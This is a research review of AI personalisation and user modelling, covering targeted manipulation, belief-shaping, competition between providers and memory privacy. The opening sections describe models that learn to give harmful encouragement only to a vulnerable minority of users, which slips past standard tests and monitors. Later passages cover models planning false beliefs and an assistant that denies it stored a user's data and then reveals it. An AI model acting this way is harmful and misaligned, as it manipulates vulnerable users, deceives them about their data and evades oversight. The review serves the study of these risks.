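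At first, all the simulated users could reward bad behaviour. A more realistic version of the therapy setting had two groups of users. Those described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement, while those described as independent rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to recognise them from their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving normally with everyone else.

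A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose 98% of users approve only of sound advice and the other 2% approve only of a harmful reply. A model that always gives sound advice earns approval 98% of the time, while one that can tell the groups apart earns it every time. In the terms of the first section, knowing the partner is worth only 0.02. But in conversations with the 2%, only the harmful reply earns approval, so training teaches the model to give it to them. The model needs no stored profile, since the cues are in the conversation. Like the better Overcooked agents, it is a single policy that adapts to its partner, but it is trained on the wrong reward.

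The behaviour was hard to detect. A tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none that involves a user from the 2%. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test results but did little to reduce the behaviour. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. When the models wrote out their reasoning, much of it justified whatever the training had rewarded.

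This result is limited evidence about today's assistants because it is old and comes from a weak model. The researchers also wrote each simulated user's gullibility into the description, which made the users unusually easy to tell apart. The result did establish that training can produce targeted manipulation without anyone intending it.

Later work partly supports this concern. *PRISM-X* found that a single round of tuning on real people's ratings made models more sycophantic, though it didn't look for targeting. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers repeatedly retrain models on new batches of user feedback, and that OpenAI had disclosed sycophancy as a risk of doing so. The paper itself studies the reverse danger, in which a user exploits the feedback to plant false knowledge that the model then passes on to everyone.

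Manipulation is also difficult to measure in people. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, on public policy, finance and health. They gave the model a hidden goal of winning people over to one option. In one condition they also instructed it to use particular manipulative techniques, and in another they told it not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how much people changed. The results also differed between topics and countries.

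A monitor that counts manipulative phrases could therefore miss the most harmful conversations, even if the model doesn't target particular users. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026) examines how to measure and detect manipulation that targets users' vulnerabilities.

### Planting beliefs through actions

An agent that can take actions can change what people believe by controlling what they see, without needing to argue. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether language models can plan this. The models received goals such as "Liam believes that Ava is in the break room" and could move characters and objects between rooms. If the belief had to be false, a model could let Liam see Ava in the break room, send him out, and then move her.

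The task reverses the belief tables from the coding-agent section. The model starts with a belief and has to arrange what the character sees so that the character comes to hold it. Harder goals combine up to three beliefs or involve what one character thinks another believes.

GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its results varied more with the story's setting than theirs did. Newer models would probably do better. The characters in the tasks never moved or became suspicious on their own, so fooling a real person would be harder.

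All the models did better at creating true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about a sixth as high when the goal included a false belief. Slater and colleagues consider this a positive sign for safety, which seems too generous. People showed the same pattern, and a false belief is harder to create because the agent has to hide the truth as well as show the character something, so the gap doesn't show that the models were reluctant to deceive. The ability to shape beliefs also has good uses, such as making sure a traveller notices a delayed flight.

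### Personalised messages that corrected beliefs

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) used a personalised model to correct mistaken beliefs. Around the 2024 US election, 1,265 people rated how far they believed statements on topics such as immigration and inflation. They then saw three other people's answers and could change their own. In the treatment group, a bot's message replaced one of the three answers. The researchers told the bot whether each statement was true, and it used news sources and a style of argument that a separate model had predicted the person would like.

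On a five-point scale, people with the bot moved 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 for those without it. (One of the paper's tables swaps the two labels, but the text and the other results support this reading.) People with the bot also chose to follow people with more accurate beliefs, even when the researchers excluded the bot from the count. About 70% followed the bot at least once, but this is less impressive than it sounds because everyone had to follow three of the six accounts on offer.

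Personalisation may have contributed little to this. The comparison group had no bot, so a generic bot with the same facts might have done just as well, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that it would have come close. The experiment does show that a persuasive model can leave people better informed if its designers give it accurate information and instruct it to convey that information. Proma and colleagues warn that a similar bot with other instructions could spread misinformation.

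### Competition between providers

Users can't rely on every company to have good intentions. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) find that competition between companies can protect users better when assistants are personalised.

Take a doctor who has to choose between drugs A and B and doesn't know which suits the patient. Two companies offer assistants that do know. The doctor gets 1 for the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Each company shares that score but gains an extra 0.5 if the doctor picks its own drug and loses 0.5 if the doctor picks its rival's. If A is the right drug:

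| Doctor's choice | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Drug B | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each company's interests differ slightly from the doctor's, but their biases cancel, so the average of their scores always equals the doctor's score. If both assistants give slanted advice that leaves the doctor worse off than honest advice would, the companies' average score is lower too, so at least one company would gain if the doctor got honest advice. That company can offer an honest assistant and the doctor will switch to it, so slanted advice from both companies is not stable.

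With many doctors, a company that must offer everyone the same assistant may withhold information, because honest advice might help the company with one doctor but hurt it more with another. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which all the companies reveal almost nothing. If each company can give each user a different assistant, it can compete for every user separately, and the argument above applies to each one. They prove that every user then does about as well as with a perfectly aligned assistant that has only the information all the companies share. Adding users with unusual interests can't break this guarantee, although it can when everyone gets the same assistant.

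The proof needs a condition called *weak market alignment*. Each provider's interests must split, at least roughly, into a separate part for each user. For each user, some weighted mix of the providers' parts must match that user's interests, as the average does in the example. If both companies sold drug A, their interests in selling it would not cancel out. In a test with opinion surveys, where demographic groups stood in for users and language models for providers, the condition held fairly well, and held better with more providers. But the models' survey answers may not reflect what the companies want users to buy or do.

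The argument also assumes that users know how each assistant behaves with them, draw the right conclusions from what it tells them, and always choose the one that serves them best. These assumptions exclude most of what makes manipulation possible. Williams and colleagues' simulated users gave good ratings to an assistant that lied about their bookings, and users who chose an assistant by such ratings would reward the wrong provider. The argument further assumes that users lose nothing by switching, but someone whose assistant has years of memories about them would lose those memories. It also requires competing providers. Collina and colleagues note that, in earlier economic models, a single provider that can send each person a private message can exploit each of them.

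## Privacy of stored and inferred user models

A company has to know something about its users to exploit them, but a user model can also harm someone unintentionally. Suppose Nadia asks an assistant to help plan her loan repayments. The assistant may keep what she told it for longer than she expects. It may infer things she never mentioned, such as her age or a recent divorce. Months later, it may mention her debts in an email to a prospective landlord.

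An assistant without memory can't record a user's debts or bring them up months later, but it can still infer things about the user from what they write in the current conversation.

### The right fact in the wrong message

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* explains what is wrong with the landlord email. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. According to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), those norms depend on the type of information, who it is about, who sends and receives it, and the conditions under which it moves. A patient who tells a doctor about their depression expects the doctor to tell a specialist if necessary, but not the patient's employer. The fact is the same in both cases, so sorting facts into "private" and "public" wouldn't capture the difference.

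Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether assistants with memory respect such norms in *CIMemories*. They invented 10 people, with roughly 147 facts about each stored in the assistant's memory. A program generated basic details such as names and addresses. A language model then added facts about three events in each person's life, such as a promotion or a partner's infidelity, covering areas like health, finance and housing. The researchers also wrote 49 tasks in which the assistant has to message someone, for example to apply for a bank loan or negotiate a lease.

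A salary belongs in a loan application but not in a note to an emergency room, so each fact needs a separate label for each task. GPT-5 labeled the facts while playing three people: one very protective of their privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. The researchers used a label only if all three always agreed. On average, a task had about 7 necessary facts, 84 inappropriate ones, and 56 that were left out because they had no agreed label.

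Each model saw all of a person's facts along with the task. *Completeness* is the share of necessary facts that its messages included. The *violation rate* is the share of facts that it revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. These are some of the results when each model wrote five versions of every message:

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% |
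| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

A letter to a university's financial aid office included the date a man's blood pressure medication went up, and a message to a landlord included the date the user's nursing licence was suspended. Models often identified the relevant area of life but not the relevant details. GPT-5 gave the financial aid office 81.7% of the necessary financial facts, along with 14.3% of the financial facts it should have withheld.

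GPT-4o leaked the least but also left out the most information the recipient needed. Leaking less doesn't always mean leaving out more, since GPT-5 leaked less than o3 and still included slightly more of that information.

The violation rate can only rise with use, because a fact counts from the first time it leaks. If a fact has a 1% chance of leaking in each message, the chance that it leaks at least once in *n* messages is

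*1 − 0.99ⁿ*

which is 33% after 40 messages. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% with five versions of each message. That is roughly 37 of a person's 147 facts over 200 or so messages. Any single message is therefore much safer than the headline figure suggests. But someone may use an assistant for years, and they can't take a fact back once the recipient has read it.

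In another test, Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary facts in memory the same and added more inappropriate ones. Violations rose steadily, while the completeness of the messages didn't change.

Telling GPT-5 to include only what was strictly required reduced the leaks, but its messages also left out more necessary facts. In a comparison of two versions of Qwen-3 30B, reasoning before answering reduced leaks with almost no loss of completeness.

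The exact rates are uncertain. GPT-5 supplied the labels and was also one of the models tested, which may have raised its score. The judge counted a leak only if a message stated the whole fact, so hints were left out. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many labels are missing from the released data, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

### Newer models and agents

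More recent models still leak when they have memory. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna 729 writing tasks, with an average of about three facts that each message could include and about three that it shouldn't. They compared several memory systems, including their own, called MilaMem:

| Memory | Tasks with a leak | Helpful messages | Helpful messages without a leak |
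|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Recent history, word for word | 69.0% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.7% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 57.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with a filter | 31.8% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

The tasks depended on personal facts, so the assistant was seldom helpful without memory. Yet if only helpful messages without a leak count, having no memory beat all five unfiltered memory systems in the study. The filter did better still. It uses a language model to check each retrieved memory and withholds sensitive facts unless the task clearly needs them. This cut leaks by almost half, at a cost of 4.8 percentage points in helpfulness. (GPT-5.6 Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made leaks more common.)

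An assistant that operates a computer can also come across private facts, even if it has no memory of its own. *Capable but Careless* (2026) describes an agent that answers a colleague's question from the user's files and includes personal calendar entries with the work ones. Across 15 agents, leakage averaged 67.9%. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke leaks, so these rates are better for ranking agents than for predicting everyday behaviour. Three simple fixes each cut leakage by 33 to 36 points and also made the agents more useful.

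Checking only outgoing messages can miss privacy violations in memory. *PiSAs* (2026) tested agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol that worked for several users. When the agents had both private and shared memory, they sent each other fewer inappropriate messages, however strict their privacy instructions were. But the violations mostly moved into the memory, where the wrong people could see the information. The rate of such violations was 35.6% to 50.0%, compared with 14.9% to 28.0% without memory.

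### What ordinary text gives away

An assistant can infer facts that the user never stated. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, which is known for this traffic manoeuvre. The researchers tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles and eight attributes, including location, income and relationship status. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. Software that removes personal details from text didn't prevent this, because the models also used regional phrases and other subtle clues.

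*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests with GPT-4o. On invented profiles with the same eight attributes, Staab and colleagues' method was right 88.7% of the time. Khan and colleagues' method was right 86.7% of the time, but it also identifies the posts behind each guess. For real Reddit users, these were typically about 3% of a person's posts. From those posts alone, a model got the person's age or sex right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. People could therefore partly protect themselves by rewriting a few posts, although their other posts may reveal the same fact.

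Conversations with a chatbot also reveal personal attributes. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves and had Llama 3.3 70B guess personal attributes from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history already contained most of the information about country and gender. Country was probably the easiest to guess partly because the filter looked for statements about age, gender, family, religion and ethnicity, so many clues to where someone lived would have remained.

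The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model misidentified half of the women as men, and it tended to assume that technical questions came from men. It assigned about half of the Pakistani users to the wrong country, often the US or the UK, and it didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. An assistant that relied on such guesses would expose personal details about some users and misjudge others, and making the model more accurate would reduce the misjudgments but increase the exposure.

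None of this requires a stored profile. A generic assistant can make the same guesses from the current conversation, and anyone who keeps the chat logs can analyse them later. But memory lets the guesses accumulate. In a small pilot in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), GPT-5.5 started with three facts about each of two invented users. After eight rounds of conversation, its memory held an average of 125 inferred attributes per user. Its instructions were to keep earlier attributes, so the total is probably higher than in normal use.

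### What commercial assistants store

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested the free versions of five assistants in June and July 2026. All five had memory on by default. They let users view, edit, delete or switch off memories to varying degrees, but the companies' policies were often unclear about how long memories are kept.

The researchers created accounts for two invented people with 83 personal attributes each, choosing unusual details that a model would be unlikely to guess. They mentioned these details in ordinary conversations without asking the assistants to remember them. They then deleted the chat history, looked at the memory page and asked about each attribute. After that, they deleted the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again.

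| Assistant | Attributes stored | Attributes on the memory page | Answers revealing the attribute, chats deleted | Answers revealing the attribute, everything deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

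The memory page can therefore be an unreliable record of the information an assistant has about its user. Asking the assistant isn't reliable either. Copilot answered that it hadn't stored a user's date of birth, then gave the date when the request was worded differently.

Deletion worked well for Gemini and Claude here, but it made almost no difference for Copilot. Some of the correct answers after deletion may have been guesses, since attributes such as relationship status have few possible values. But guessing can't easily explain why ChatGPT's answers still included a user's ulcerative colitis or approval for an H-1B work visa. The companies acknowledge that deletion can take time, so some of this information may have disappeared later. They may also have changed their products since the summer.

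Pasting text into a chat can create memories by accident. When the researchers pasted in emails and documents containing phrases such as "remember this", Copilot stored 65.1% of the attributes instead of 39.8%. Claude had stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers or email addresses, from ordinary conversations, but it stored half of the identifiers in the pasted text.

Gemini could also send emails on its own. In tests with prompts designed to draw out memories, 31.9% of its attempts revealed the attribute in question to an outside recipient, although the user hadn't mentioned it in that conversation. The leaked facts included a home address, an immigration status and a miscarriage.

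The memories that assistants store about real users contain similar material. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. Jarin and colleagues cite the paper as finding that users had not asked for 96% of the entries, and that 28% contained personal information.

### What EU law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", which is broad enough to include guesses. In the *Nowak* case (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. An assistant's note that its user is probably in debt should also count as personal data.

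The regulation defines *profiling* as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, finances, interests or behaviour. It generally allows profiling, but a company needs a legal basis for it. People also have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. A chatbot that shortens its answers for an expert is unlikely to have such an effect, but a system that turns down loan applications would.

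Users can ask for a copy of their personal data, have mistakes corrected and, in some cases, have the data erased. These rights can apply to inferences as well as to what the user said. The right to move data to another provider is narrower, because it covers only data the user provided. Someone who switches assistants may therefore be entitled to take their chats but not the profile the company built from them.

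Erasure is simplest when the user model is a separate file, and much harder when the user's data has helped train the model. The UK's data protection regulator, which applies similar rules, wrote in draft guidance quoted by Jarin and colleagues that erasure "may not be possible without retraining the model". The designers of PRISM-X's personal model could easily delete one user's ten weights, but that user's ratings also helped shape the components that everyone shares. A pooled model has the same problem, even though it has no user profiles.

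Jarin and colleagues want regulators to make companies disclose all user information that can influence an assistant's later behaviour. They also want deletion to mean that the information no longer appears in any answer or action. Under these rules, companies would be legally required to provide a complete memory page.

### Protections and what they cost

An accurate, editable profile reduces an assistant's usefulness only slightly and lets users correct mistakes that make the assistant worse, but making the profile accurate is hard. When Goel and colleagues had users ask what an assistant remembered about a topic, the answers scored between 65.9% and 84.0% for completeness and accuracy. The best system carried out 47% of requests to delete a fact, and no system carried out more than 3.7% of requests to change one. The test is strict, since after a change the assistant must also update other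 facts that depend on it, and a request counts as a failure if the assistant never learned the original fact. Even a successful deletion may be incomplete. For example, MilaMem hides a deleted memory from its searches but keeps a copy in its raw log.

A profile page also leaves out what a model infers during a conversation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found information about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the internal state of an open chatbot. They built a dashboard that showed the chatbot's estimates next to the chat as they changed, and let users alter them to see how its behaviour changed. Participants liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. But the dashboard covers only four attributes, and it requires access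 to the model's internals and requires users to watch a second display while they talk.

Users can instead tell a memory system not to store certain things. Goel and colleagues tested rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information" on MilaMem. When a language model enforced the rules, at most 15.6% of the prohibited facts were still retrievable, but the system also lost 15.5% of the facts it was allowed to keep. That is a fairly large loss for someone with one sensitive topic, though a better model might reduce it.

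Storing the profile on the user's own device, as OpenHands does with its developer profiles, keeps the company from holding a permanent copy. But if the model runs on the company's servers, the device still has to send the relevant parts of the profile there with each request. Local storage also wouldn't prevent a leak like the landlord email, because an assistant can reveal a fact from a local file as easily as one from a server. Running the model on the device as well would keep the data away from the company, but a model that fits on a phone is usually weaker than one that runs on a server.

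Automatic expiry would limit how much an assistant stores about its user. The CIMemories results suggest that removing irrelevant facts would reduce leaks without making messages less complete. However, expiry removes memories by age, which is a poor guide to relevance. For example, an allergy a user mentioned once, three years ago, may be the most important fact in their profile.

Another option is to keep separate memories for different areas of life. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, in *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, reorganise the same memories into fixed domains, flexible domains or a two-level tree. Separating health from finance would keep the blood pressure medication out of the letter to the financial aid office, but it wouldn't keep out unnecessary financial details, which CIMemories found to be a common kind of leak. It could also block facts the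 recipient needs, such as an illness that explains why a family's income fell.

Designers can also train models to judge what belongs in a message. *It Takes Two* (2026) did this with a small model, Qwen3-4B. After 48 CIMemories tasks, the trained model's violation rate was below 5%, compared with about 26% for the original. The violation rate doesn't measure how much necessary information the trained model kept. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), however, reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can lead it to bring up sensitive memories where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

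Asking the user avoids wrong guesses, and participants in PRISM-X were more comfortable being asked than having things inferred about them. But questions take the user's time and don't guarantee privacy. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that asked harmless-looking questions to work out where people lived and other personal details. A question protects the user only if the user can tell how the answer will be used. "Should I mention your debts to the landlord?" makes the use clear, and an assistant would need to ask it only when it was about to send a sensitive fact to someone new.
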